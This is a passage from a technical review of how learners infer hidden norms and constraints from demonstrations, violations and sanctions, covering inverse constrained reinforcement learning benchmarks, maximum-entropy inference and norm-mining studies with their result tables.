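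Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues stopped counting missed constraints in a 2022 follow-up, *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*. They argued that this count can mislead, because no learner could discover blocked cells in a corner that no reasonable path goes near. The bottom row of the table supports this argument. But a testbed that counts only false alarms gives a perfect score to a learner that returns no constraints. The designer can instead calculate before the test how much evidence the demonstrations should provide about each forbidden cell, and count misses only where that evidence is substantial.

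### A random agent as the baseline

The calculation above compares the demonstrator with a norm-blind agent that still tries to reach the goal. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, like Kasenberg and Scheutz, use an agent that acts at random instead. If the demonstrators always comply, each demonstration favours a candidate norm by a factor of 1/p, where p is the chance that random actions would satisfy the norm. Among the candidates that fit all the demonstrations, the search therefore ranks highest the one that random behaviour satisfies least often, which is usually the strictest.

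The grammar includes a stricter norm, "never step in water", and any run that follows it also satisfies the rule about drying off. If none of the five demonstrations had touched water, they would have provided no evidence for the hidden norm over the stricter one. At least one demonstrator must have got wet and dried off before recharging. In general, demonstrators need to do things that the hidden norm permits but a stricter norm would forbid.

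An unused corner can therefore bias a comparison between learners. A learner that has a label for the corner and uses a random agent as its baseline counts the demonstrators' absence as evidence of a prohibition, because the random agent enters the corner and they never do. An ICRL method that keeps only the smallest set of constraints ignores the corner. The first learner gains points by luck if the hidden norm forbids the corner and loses points if it doesn't. The designer can avoid both outcomes by giving some demonstrators a goal in every permitted part of the grid.

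Later versions of this approach changed the search and the model of the demonstrator. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) extended the search to finite automata, so the designer no longer has to write a grammar of formulas.

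### Norms that no demonstration can separate

Several norms would produce the same six-step route in the carpet room, so a large factor against "no norm" does not show which of them the demonstrators follow. To show how to separate these norms, we can number the cells on the straight line from 1 to 5, with the start at 1, the carpet at 3 and the goal at 5.

| Rival norm | Change to the testbed | Route under "never carpet" | Route under the rival |
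|---|---|---|---|
| Never step from cell 2 to cell 3 | Swap the start and the goal | Detour, six steps | Straight across, four steps |
| Visit the middle of the detour before the goal | Start at cell 4 | Straight to the goal, one step | Back to the middle of the detour, then to the goal, five steps |
| Keep away from the person who sits by the carpet | Move the person out of the room | Detour, six steps | Straight across, four steps |
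| Never enter cell 3 | Move the carpet to the middle of the detour | Straight across, four steps | Detour over the carpet, six steps |

New starts and goals can rule out the norms in the top two rows. Ruling out the norms in the other two rows requires changing the room, because the carpet, cell 3 and the seated person always coincide in the original. The strength of this evidence again depends on how many extra steps the detour takes. With the start and goal swapped, "never step from cell 2 to cell 3" permits both routes, so one detour counts against it by a factor of 8.4.

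*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) formalizes this problem by defining two formulas as equivalent relative to an environment if every run the environment allows satisfies both or neither. A program can check this by searching combinations of an environment state and the part of each formula still to be satisfied. The search either finds a run that satisfies only one of the formulas or shows that none exists.

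Roy and Huang's learner shows such runs to a teacher, who says whether each one is acceptable. They tested it with a simulated teacher on 16 hidden formulas in four small environments of 62 to 154 states, including a taxi task and rooms with a locked door. It started with ten labelled runs and needed only 2.5 more on average to identify the hidden formula. On a separate set of 20 formulas, where the learner could ask about any sequence of events, it needed 6.2. An environment can reduce the number of questions by removing some of the distinctions between formulas, so the formula the learner returns may be wrong in a different environment. Roy and Huang also gave the learner a limit on formula size only one symbol above the true size.

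A testbed based on demonstrations needs a stricter check, because it has no teacher to label violations. "Never carpet" forbids crossing the carpet from right to left, while "never step from cell 2 to cell 3" allows it. A teacher could distinguish the two norms by labeling one such run, but demonstrations from cell 1 to cell 5 can't distinguish them. The designer should run a planner under each rival norm for every start and goal in the testbed and confirm that at least one pair leads to different routes. The carpet room has eight cells, so there are at most 56 pairs of different cells to check.

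Kasenberg and Scheutz's cleaning task, which has no spatial grid, fails this check. A state records the amount of dirt, the battery level and whether the robot is docked. The hidden norm was to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The learner received three ten-step demonstrations, which were identical because nothing in the task is random. Kasenberg and Scheutz report that their search did generate this norm but ranked it below the shorter "the room is always eventually clean", so more computing time would not have changed the result. The shorter norm also fitted slightly better, at −75.16 against −75.11, where lower is better.

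The environment would have to give the robot another way to clean. If a broom removed dirt twice as fast as the vacuum, an agent whose only goal was a clean room would use the broom, while one that followed the hidden norm would keep vacuuming. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest a similar approach for future work, where the learner would design new tasks with the same propositions and ask the demonstrator to perform them.

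Errors in the recordings can also hide the difference between two norms. If a sensor reports bare floor as carpet, a compliant run looks like a violation, and a learner that requires a perfect fit will reject the correct norm. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this by considering all the runs within a set distance of the recorded one. On uncertain recordings, its method learned formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. The two norms should therefore lead to routes that differ by more than the likely recording error.

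## Benchmark suites for learning constraints with known cost functions

A planner can supply the demonstrations in a small grid. A simulated walking robot is too complex for that, because its state may contain a hundred joint angles and speeds, so its demonstrators have to learn their behaviour by trial and error. Benchmark suites for inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) save researchers from repeating this training. They supply environments, hidden constraints and recorded demonstrations, so that different learners can attempt the same tasks.

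### Planting a cost and hiding it

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built what they describe as the first benchmark for ICRL. They chose not to use recordings of real drivers as demonstrations because nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers obey, which would leave no ground truth. They planted constraints instead, in four steps:

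1. The designer writes a cost function that returns 1 if an action breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise.
2. An expert agent trains with access to this cost. On the robot and driving tasks it uses PPO-Lagrange, which adds a price for violations to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The price rises while the agent's expected cost exceeds the limit and falls once the cost is below it.
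3. The designer runs the trained expert and keeps the runs without violations as demonstrations.
4. The learner receives the demonstrations, the task reward and a simulator, but not the cost. It infers a constraint and trains an agent under it, and the designer applies the hidden cost function to that agent's behaviour.

The expert in step 2 is the norm oracle, and a PPO agent trained without the cost is the norm-blind agent. The oracle is imperfect because it also had to learn its behaviour. On some of the easier tasks, agents trained under an inferred constraint did better than the expert.

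### Maximum-entropy constraint inference

Many of the learners tested on such suites share a model of the demonstrator that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced for IRL in 2008. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to constraints, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still builds on it. The model is called "maximum entropy" because it picks the most random behaviour that matches the demonstrators' average features. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory ξ grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ). A constraint C removes the trajectories that break it, and each remaining trajectory has the probability

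P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that C permits. For N independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply:

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_N | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N

If C forbids any of the demonstrations, the product is zero. The reward and the demonstrations are fixed, so the learner can raise this probability only by making Z(C) smaller, which means forbidding trajectories that no demonstrator took. If a norm-blind agent would break C with probability p, imposing C multiplies Z by 1 − p and the probability of each demonstration by 1/(1 − p). This is the factor calculated earlier for the carpet room, where 1 − p was the share of norm-blind runs that avoid the carpet. Among the constraints that the demonstrators never break, the most likely is the one that a norm-blind agent would break most often.

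However, this rule forbids too much if nothing limits the candidates. Forbidding more never increases Z(C), so a constraint that forbids every state and action missing from the demonstrations always has the highest probability. Suppose the walled carpet room also has a ten-step route through a corner. The model gives the six-step detour a probability of 11.9% with no constraint, 98.2% if the carpet is forbidden, and 100% if the corner is forbidden too. Forbidding the corner improves the fit slightly, although the demonstrators may have avoided it only because the route is long.

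This is why ICRL methods look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. One option is to subtract a penalty for the size of the set, which the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues writes as α|C|, where α sets the penalty's weight. But the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features, so Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature. At each step, their algorithm adds the constraint that rules out the most remaining probability without ruling out a demonstration. After two steps, the set rules out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and the guarantee never drops below 63% however many constraints the algorithm adds.

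The algorithm stops when forbidding the next item would not improve the fit by more than a threshold. It measures fit by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution of trajectories matches the observed one. If every demonstrator takes the six-step route, forbidding the carpet reduces the divergence by 2.11 and forbidding the corner reduces it by 0.018. With Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, the algorithm forbids only the carpet. If the route through the corner took eight steps, forbidding the corner would reduce the divergence by 0.127, so the algorithm would forbid it as well.

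Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations. The drawback is that one demonstration and a thousand identical ones lead to the same decision. In the eight-step case, a single demonstration favours forbidding the corner by a factor of only 1.14, but the algorithm still forbids it. In their experiments with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm fitted the data closely, but many of its constraints were false.

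They tested the method on a 9×9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It found forbidden states, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot cells. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and marked three cells outside it.

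### Replacing the list with a neural network

Checking constraints one by one requires a finite list of states and a known model of the environment. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements by training a neural network ζ that gives every state and action a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The value of a trajectory is the product of the values of its steps, and this product replaces the strict test of whether the trajectory obeys C. The likelihood then changes with the network's parameters at the rate

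average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ over runs of the current policy

The first term raises ζ where the demonstrators go, and the second lowers it where the learner's policy goes. In the carpet room, the learner walks straight across the carpet until it learns the constraint, so ζ falls on the carpet and rises on the demonstrators' detour. The two terms cancel on the cells that both routes share. As in other ICRL methods, the learner alternates between updating the constraint and retraining its policy. Instead of explicitly counting forbidden items, this method uses a penalty that keeps ζ close to 1 unless the data support a lower value.

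Anwar and colleagues tested this method on two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, so the hidden constraint blocked every position with x < −3. The method matched the expert on both robots, as did an alternative that adds log ζ to the reward as a penalty. The two methods differed only in a later test on other robots. A plain classifier, trained to distinguish expert runs from those of an agent that ignored the norm, did much worse.

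### Seven tasks and a set of grids

The 2022 benchmark keeps these two robots and their limit and adds three more tasks in the same physics simulator, MuJoCo. It also has a driving task with two alternative limits.

| Task | Hidden limit | Why a norm-blind agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | x ≥ −3 | Moving backwards is easier |
| Ant | x ≥ −3 | Moving backwards is easier |
| Walker | x ≥ −3 | Moving backwards is easier |
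| Swimmer | x ≤ 0.5 | Moving forwards is easier |
| Pendulum on a cart | x ≥ −0.015 | The reward is higher on the left |
| Highway, speed | At most 40 m/s | Breaking the limit earns more reward |
| Highway, distance | At least 20 m to other cars | Breaking the limit earns more reward |

The highway task uses HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. The agent controls one car while the others follow their recorded paths. It has to reach its destination without crashing, leaving the road or running out of time. The demonstrations come from trained agents, not from the recorded drivers.

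They chose limits that the norm-blind agent tended to break but the informed expert could keep while still doing the task. Speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s were unsuitable because many recorded cars were already going faster when the scenario began. Minimum distances of 40 and 60 m were also unsuitable because even the expert kept leaving the road to preserve the gap. The chosen minimum is 20 m, a third of the roughly 60 m required by the usual two-second rule at the average speed of about 30 m/s.

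The suite also includes four maps on a 7×7 grid, where an experimenter can compare the recovered constraint with the true one cell by cell.

### Four learners and two scores

Liu and colleagues compared four learners. Two resemble the competing methods in the 2021 experiments: a classifier that learns to tell expert runs from generated ones, and an adversarial method that adds log ζ to the reward. The third is Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy method. The fourth, Liu and colleagues' own variational method, replaces the single value ζ with a probability distribution over how permissible each action is. The agent has to satisfy constraints sampled from this distribution, which makes it more cautious where the demonstrations leave doubt.

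The suite's two scores are the violation rate, which is the probability that the agent breaks the hidden constraint at least once in a run, and feasible reward, which is the reward the agent collects before any violation. The results tables instead define feasible reward as the reward from runs with no violation. But Liu and colleagues probably used the first definition, because the adversarial method broke the constraint in every pendulum run and still had a feasible reward of 0.85.

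Each cell below gives the violation rate followed by the feasible reward.

| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum-entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0%; 3,478 | 47%; 870 | 40%; 3,025 | 0%; 3,806 |
| Ant | 0%; 7,214 | 0%; 11,956 | 0%; 8,546 | 2%; 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 100%; 0.85 | 58%; 5.7 | 73%; 1.0 | 39%; 6.6 |
| Walker | 0%; 28 | 0%; 49 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93 |
| Swimmer | 42%; 578 | 84%; 142 | 88%; 64 | 59%; 191 |
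| Highway, speed | 14%; −19 | 33%; −0.3 | 31%; 1.0 | 24%; −0.9 |
| Highway, distance | 19%; −17 | 33%; 3.8 | 41%; 2.2 | 31%; 4.6 |

No method was best on every task. The variational method earned the most reward on four of the seven tasks and never violated the constraint on the half-cheetah, but it did so in 39% of pendulum runs and 59% of swimmer runs. The adversarial method had the lowest violation rate, or tied for it, on six tasks. One of these was the highway task, where it also earned by far the lowest reward because its car often left the road. An agent that barely does its task can therefore have a low violation rate, so reward and violation rate have to be read together.

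All four methods do poorly on the pendulum task. The agent earns 0.1 points for each step the cart is at or to the right of zero, and 1 point for each step it is to the left of −0.01. A run lasts up to 100 steps. An agent that kept the pole balanced on the right for a whole run would earn 10 points without breaking the constraint, which is more than any of the four methods averaged.

Small differences in the table may not mean much. Liu and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds on the robot tasks and three on the highway. Their significance tests compare repeated runs of agents trained with one seed, then average the p-values over seeds. This shows whether two trained agents differ, but not whether retraining them would reverse their ranking. Repeating the whole comparison would take roughly 440 to 690 machine-hours, based on their figures of two to four hours per seed for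 a robot task and 10 to 12 for the highway.

Hiding both the speed and distance limits in the same highway task reduced reward significantly compared with the single-limit tasks, while violation rates stayed about the same. Random noise in the robots' movements made little difference until it became large, even though the maximum-entropy formula holds exactly only in deterministic environments. Moderate noise even reduced violations for the classifier and the maximum-entropy method, because it led them to infer stricter constraints. Learning from experts who sometimes broke the limit raised violation rates.

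### Known rewards and simple limits

The suite gives every learner the true task reward, so it cannot measure how well a learner would separate the task from the norm without that reward, or how well the learner would cope with a reward that contains errors.

Each of the seven limits is also a single threshold on one quantity. Two testbeds from 2025 and 2026 use more complex constraints. Cho and colleagues hide temporal-logic constraints and compare their method with ICRL methods whose constraints depend only on the current state and action. They count a run as a violation if any step breaks the hidden formula. They test in the training environments and in 18 new ones.

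Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite for training agents with known safety costs. They hide the costs and replace the trained experts with people, who recorded 40 demonstrations per task by steering with a keyboard. They compare their method, SafeQIL, with several others, including the variational method from the 2022 benchmark. SafeQIL lowers the value of actions in states unlike those in the demonstrations, without inferring a constraint.

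Each cell below gives the average safety cost per run followed by the reward. The norm-blind agent is PPO with the settings used for the variational method.

| Task | Norm-blind PPO | Variational | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 57.2; 26.7 | 63.0; 21.9 | 34.2; 5.3 | 0; 11.4 |
| Circle within a boundary | 408.7; 32.6 | 5.5; 26.3 | 29.3; 27.1 | 0; 24.3 |
| Press buttons with a car | 431.8; 11.7 | 34.7; −14.1 | 70.1; −3.8 | 0; 14.1 |
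| Push an object with a car | 238.6; 0.7 | 55.8; −9.1 | 57.2; −0.6 | 0; 7.5 |

The variational method did best on the circle task, whose only constraint, a boundary, most resembles those of the 2022 benchmark. It cut the cost there by about 99% compared with PPO and kept most of the reward. Among scattered obstacles, its cost was no lower than that of an agent given no information about the constraint. It lowered the cost on the two car tasks, but its rewards were far below that agent's. Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned it only on the obstacle task, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its failure there but might partly explain the low rewards on the car tasks.

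### Scoring the recovered constraint

Both scores in the 2022 benchmark measure the final agent's behaviour, which can look right even when the recovered constraint is wrong. On the 7×7 grids, most methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but the constraints they recovered differed significantly from the true ones and usually covered too many cells. Penalising the constraint's size had little effect.

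The half-cheetah task could hide a similar error. Its reward depends on distance covered, and forward movement is unrestricted. An agent with any limit a short way behind its starting point therefore does best by running forward, whether the limit is at −1 or −3. The violation rate mainly shows whether the learner blocked backward movement at all.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, compared the recovered limit with the true one. They gave the learner the constraint's form, a threshold on x, and had it estimate the value, which was −3.0 for both the half-cheetah and the ant. From one expert run per task, their method returned −2.98 for the half-cheetah and −2.05 for the ant. ICSDICE, a 2024 method that learns constraints from fixed datasets, returned −1.23 and −3.99, although it also learned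 from runs by less skilled agents.

For constraints of unknown shape, Zhang and colleagues use a method called CF-KKT. It learns a model of the environment from the demonstrations, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and predicts the results. If a changed action sequence would earn more reward than the expert's, the method treats it as evidence of a violation, because an optimal expert would have chosen it if it were allowed. The reasoning is similar to that behind maximum-entropy inference, but the learner never has to try a forbidden action.

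CF-KKT was tested on five robot tasks from ICSDICE, including versions of the half-cheetah and ant tasks. It received 50,000 recorded expert steps, while the competing methods received these plus 200,000 steps from worse agents, some of which may have broken the constraint. CF-KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. On the blocked ant task, it violated the constraint on 15.3 of 1,000 steps with a return of 2,449, compared with 82.3 steps and a return of 2,265 for ICSDICE.

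These figures are not comparable with the 2022 violation rates, which count runs containing a violation rather than individual steps. An agent that violates a constraint on 15 of 1,000 steps in every run would have a 100% violation rate on the 2022 measure.

Zhang and colleagues also drew the recovered constraints on maps of four mazes. For every method, they marked the 15% of the map with the highest learned cost as forbidden. They then divided the area shared by the true and predicted forbidden regions by the total area covered by either, so a perfect map scores 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. Because every method forbids the same share of the map, the score compares the location and shape of the predicted regions but cannot show whether a method forbids too much, which was the main error on the 7×7 grids.

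## Norm violators and observed sanctions as evidence

The recorded expert runs in most benchmark suites contain no violations. In most real communities, some people break the norms and others react, and an observer can learn from both. Someone in the carpet room who is testing the candidate norm "never carpet" might see four kinds of event:

- **Compliance:** a demonstrator takes the detour.
- **An unpunished violation:** a demonstrator crosses the carpet and nobody reacts.
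- **A punished violation:** a demonstrator steps on the carpet and someone scolds it at once.
- **A sanction with an unclear cause:** someone scolds a demonstrator after a run in which it did several things that could have provoked the reaction.

These labels depend on the candidate norm. If carpet is in fact permitted, the "unpunished violation" is an act that nobody had a reason to punish.

### What a sanction is worth

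Suppose that forbidden acts draw a sanction with probability 0.6 and permitted acts with probability 0.05. A sanction after a step onto the carpet multiplies the odds of "never carpet" against no norm by 0.6/0.05 = 12, while the absence of a sanction multiplies them by 0.4/0.95 ≈ 0.42. One sanctioned step and three unsanctioned ones together multiply the odds by 12 × 0.42³ ≈ 0.9, which leaves them nearly unchanged.

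The crossing itself also counts as evidence, because people who follow the norm do not cross. Cranefield and colleagues model this with a simple demonstrator that first decides whether to comply. If it complies, it chooses among the plans that the norm allows, and otherwise it chooses among all plans. If it complies with probability c, a crossing multiplies the odds by 1 − c. A detour multiplies them by c/s + (1 − c), where s is the share of norm-blind demonstrators who would take the detour anyway. In the walled carpet room s is 12%. With c = 0.7, the four kinds of event have these values:

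| Event | Factor from the route | Factor from the reaction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, no sanction | 6.2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Crossing, no sanction | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Crossing, sanction on the carpet | 0.3 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Crossing, sanction for an unknown step | 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

In the last row, the observer knows only that at least one of the four steps drew a sanction. The probability of this is 1 − 0.4 × 0.95³ = 66% under the norm and 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% without it. This favors the norm by a factor of 3.5, which only just offsets the evidence against it from the crossing.

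A punished violation is weaker evidence here than a detour, because few people would take a longer route without a reason. If the route over the carpet were two steps longer than the alternative, avoiding the carpet would raise the odds that the norm exists by a factor of only 1.1, while a punished crossing would still raise them by 3.6. Sanctions are therefore most useful for learning norms that compliant behaviour hardly reveals.

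### Learning from compliance alone

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, a paper that they first presented at a 2013 workshop, leave sanctions out altogether. Their observer has a plan library, which breaks a task such as "travel to Paris" into subtasks and finally into single actions. For each recorded run, it does the following:

1. It works out which plan the demonstrator was following, much as a parser recovers the structure of a sentence from its words.
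2. It marks everything the demonstrator did as not forbidden for that task.
3. It keeps as possible obligations only the things that every run of the task has included.
4. It generates all other plans that reach the same goal. Anything in them that the demonstrator did not do becomes a possible prohibition, unless some run has already shown that it is not forbidden.

After one detour around a carpet, crossing the carpet is a possible prohibition and entering each cell of the detour is a possible obligation. Later runs with other starts and goals remove the false obligations. But this elimination step assumes that nobody ever breaks a norm, so a single crossing permanently removes the carpet from the list of possible prohibitions.

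Oren and Meneguzzi therefore add a version that counts the evidence for and against each possible norm and accepts the norm if the ratio of evidence for to evidence against exceeds a threshold. If seven of ten demonstrators avoid the carpet, the ratio is 7 to 3, so with a threshold of 2 this version would accept the prohibition.

The count ignores the length of the alternative plans, so an out-of-the-way corner will look forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi concede that differences in plan cost produce such false norms. Their method also marks a cell as forbidden if it can be reached only through forbidden cells. They argue that this does no harm because a compliant agent could never get there, but that no longer holds if a test room has another route to the cell.

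Oren and Meneguzzi report only one test, from unpublished work, in which a newcomer watched other agents drive around a road network. The hidden norms concerned places to visit or avoid and manoeuvres such as left turns. An earlier form of the method found the norms when every driver complied, but returned many false obligations when given only a few runs. Oren and Meneguzzi give no error rates and did not test the counting version.

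### Learning from compliance, violations and sanctions together

The Bayesian method of Cranefield and colleagues, which they outlined in 2015 and published in full in 2016, uses both the route and the reaction. For the reaction it needs three rates: the chance m that someone punishes a step for reasons unrelated to any norm, the chance d that someone notices a violation, and the chance r that they then punish it. A step that violates the candidate norm draws a sanction with probability

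m + (1 − m) · d · r

and any other step does so with probability m. A sanctioned violation therefore multiplies the odds by the first number divided by the second, and an unsanctioned one multiplies them by 1 − d · r. Stray punishments weaken the evidence from a sanction but do not affect the evidence from silence.

In the experiments, m was 0.01 and both d and r were 0.99, so about 98% of violations drew a sanction. At these rates, one sanction multiplies the odds by 98. Because enforcement is almost perfect, one unsanctioned violation divides them by 50, which cancels most of a sanction's effect.

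Cranefield and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, using agents that moved through a random graph of 35 nodes under seven hidden norms. They repeated each test 50 times. The earlier methods were the counting version of plan recognition and a data-mining method by Savarimuthu and colleagues, which looks for events that tend to come before a sanction. Each learner then planned with the norms it had inferred. Precision is the share of its plans that complied with the hidden norms, and recall is the share of compliant plans that it would still use. The table gives precision followed by recall after 20 observed runs.

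| Chance that a demonstrator disregards the norms | Bayesian | Data mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65%; 96% | 45%; 5% | 0%; 0% |
| 30% | 67%; 85% | 5%; 1% | 0%; 0% |
| 60% | 62%; 81% | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% |
| 100% | 57%; 74% | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% |

The bottom row isolates the value of sanctions. A demonstrator that disregards the norms chooses at random among all plans, so its route carries no information about them. In that row, the Bayesian learner learned about the norms only from sanctions.

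Plan recognition scored zero even when demonstrators almost always complied, which is the case it was built for. After 20 runs it had inferred about 27 norms, and these ruled out every plan that the hidden norms allowed. Cranefield and colleagues had set its threshold to 0.5, so it could accept a norm even when the evidence against it was almost twice as strong as the evidence for it. It might have done better with a higher threshold.

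The Bayesian method also had an advantage because the hidden norms came from its own language and the simulated demonstrators chose their plans by the procedure its formula assumes. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in languages but consider the comparison valid because they scored behaviour instead of formulas. Scoring behaviour does not remove the advantage of knowing how the demonstrators choose plans.

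The precision figures are also hard to interpret. With 1% violations, precision was 63% after one run and 65% after 20, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. The learner mostly discovered what it was allowed to do. Cranefield and colleagues report no result for a norm-blind agent, so it is unclear how much of the 65% precision reflects learning.

They also ran their method with and without sanctions. When 30% of demonstrators ignored the norms, seeing sanctions improved precision but reduced recall, probably because stray punishments made some permitted plans look forbidden. However, in both their conclusion and their 2015 abstract, they say that sanctions substantially improved recall.

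### Which methods need sanctions

Alcaraz's thesis reviews 35 methods of norm mining, the extraction of norms from behaviour, records or text. According to its summary table, roughly three quarters of them have some way to detect prohibitions without enforcement. Some look for acts that are unusually rare or missing from an expected sequence. Plan recognition methods look for acts that people avoid while pursuing a goal. Methods that read contracts or laws look for words such as "must not", so they need neither violations nor sanctions.

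The table is unreliable for individual methods. It lists the data mining method of Savarimuthu and colleagues as working without enforcement, but Cranefield, who helped develop that method, and his co-authors describe it as depending on sanction signals. The entry for Bayesian norm identification is blank, although that method also ran without sanctions. A designer should check what input each learner takes before deciding what the testbed must record.

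The review also covers learners that find norms by trial and error, breaking them and learning from the penalties. A testbed has to let these learners act and penalize their violations, whereas the other learners only need recordings. Violations during training should count against them in the comparison.

### Whose rule is it?

A person who scolds someone may be enforcing a shared norm or expressing a personal dislike. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied how people tell these apart. They showed 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table instead of returning it, and in the other, a pedestrian drops paper in the street. In each story, a bystander sees this and either asks the person to correct it or says nothing. Participants rated how likely it was that a norm existed and what each character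 wanted.

Belief in the norm fell when the diner broke it and rose again if the bystander objected. Tan and Ong modelled these judgments with small Bayesian networks in which the two characters have separate desires but are subject to the same norm, so the bystander's objection can change what an observer believes about the diner's obligations. Their preferred model, in which the norm affects both desires and actions, had an average correlation of 0.94 with the ratings.

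The littering story provides the better evidence that the norm belongs in the model. Removing the norm reduced the correlation from 0.93 to 0.77 in that story, while in the tray story a model with desires alone did as well as the preferred model, at 0.94. Before they saw anyone act, many participants were already sure that the norms existed, which left little room for compliance to raise their belief. Tan and Ong suggest using a more alien setting. An arbitrary norm in an artificial world would meet this need, and people's judgments there could serve as a benchmark for the learners.

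### Shared norms without sanctions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (the Tan of the 2019 study) applied the assumption of shared norms in a simulated world. They use Markov games, which extend MDPs to several agents, each with its own reward. In their norm-augmented version, each agent also assigns each candidate norm a probability that everyone follows it nearly all the time. An agent loses reward when it violates a norm it believes in.

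A learner predicts what a reward-seeking planner would do under each candidate norm, compares the predictions with what the other agents do, and updates the probability of each norm. Considering every combination of norms would take too long, so it evaluates each norm as if it were the only one.

The world comes from Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent games from DeepMind. Agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has a territory and an appearance that marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or neither. One hidden norm forbids taking apples from someone else's territory. Another requires cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. In the main experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five such norms, and had to identify those norms among 68 candidates. Each of the 13 runs lasted 300 steps.

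By the end of a run, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the true norms with a probability of at least 0.95. Only 32% of the norms it accepted were true, down from 47% a quarter of the way through, so watching for longer led it to accept more false norms as well as more true ones. With a single hidden norm, only 6% of the norms it accepted were true.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan trace these errors to several causes, and sanctions would help with only some of them. The farmer was supposed to pay the cleaner in apples but often could not catch up with it, and the newcomer's belief in this norm reached only about 0.4. If someone had scolded the farmer for not paying, the newcomer could have distinguished a failed attempt to pay from the absence of a norm.

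The newcomer also came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The cleaners never let it get that dirty, so the newcomer never saw whether moving in those conditions would be punished, and sanctions cannot correct the belief. The testbed would need some runs in which the river gets that dirty and agents move without being punished.

Overlap between candidate norms caused further errors. A rule that applies above 30% pollution also covers everything above 40%, and a learner that evaluates each norm separately can accept both. Sanctions or violators could solve this only if they appeared at pollution levels between the two thresholds.

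Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out because they wanted to study how agents learn norms separately from why agents obey them. Sanctions affect both, since they are evidence of a norm and a reason to comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest three ways to add sanctions: as a built-in action, as retaliation that agents learn for themselves, or as a further norm that obliges agents to punish violators. For comparing learners, the built-in action is the easiest to control because the designer can set its probability directly.

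### Learning from public sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) also used Melting Pot but made sanctions the main source of evidence. Agents can zap one another with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Whenever one agent is in range of another and able to zap it, every agent learns what the potential zapper saw and whether it fired. Zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping as approval.

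Each agent trains a classifier on these events to predict which scenes lead to a zap. The agent then receives a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty for zapping when it does not. Zaps and non-zaps have equal total weight during training, so an ideal classifier would predict disapproval for any kind of scene that leads to zaps more often than average, even if most scenes of that kind lead to none.

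In one of the two games, 16 agents plant berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the berries, so the agents can earn more by settling on one colour. However, half prefer red and half prefer green. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so others can see who has stopped contributing. Over 20 training runs, the classifier raised the dominant colour's average share to more than half and increased the group's total reward. Some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred. In the other game, agents must agree which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, and the classifier again increased the total reward.

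In these games, agents zap each other to get at berries as well as to sanction violations, so a zap may have nothing to do with a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifier may first learn a pattern like "zap anyone who might compete with you for a berry".

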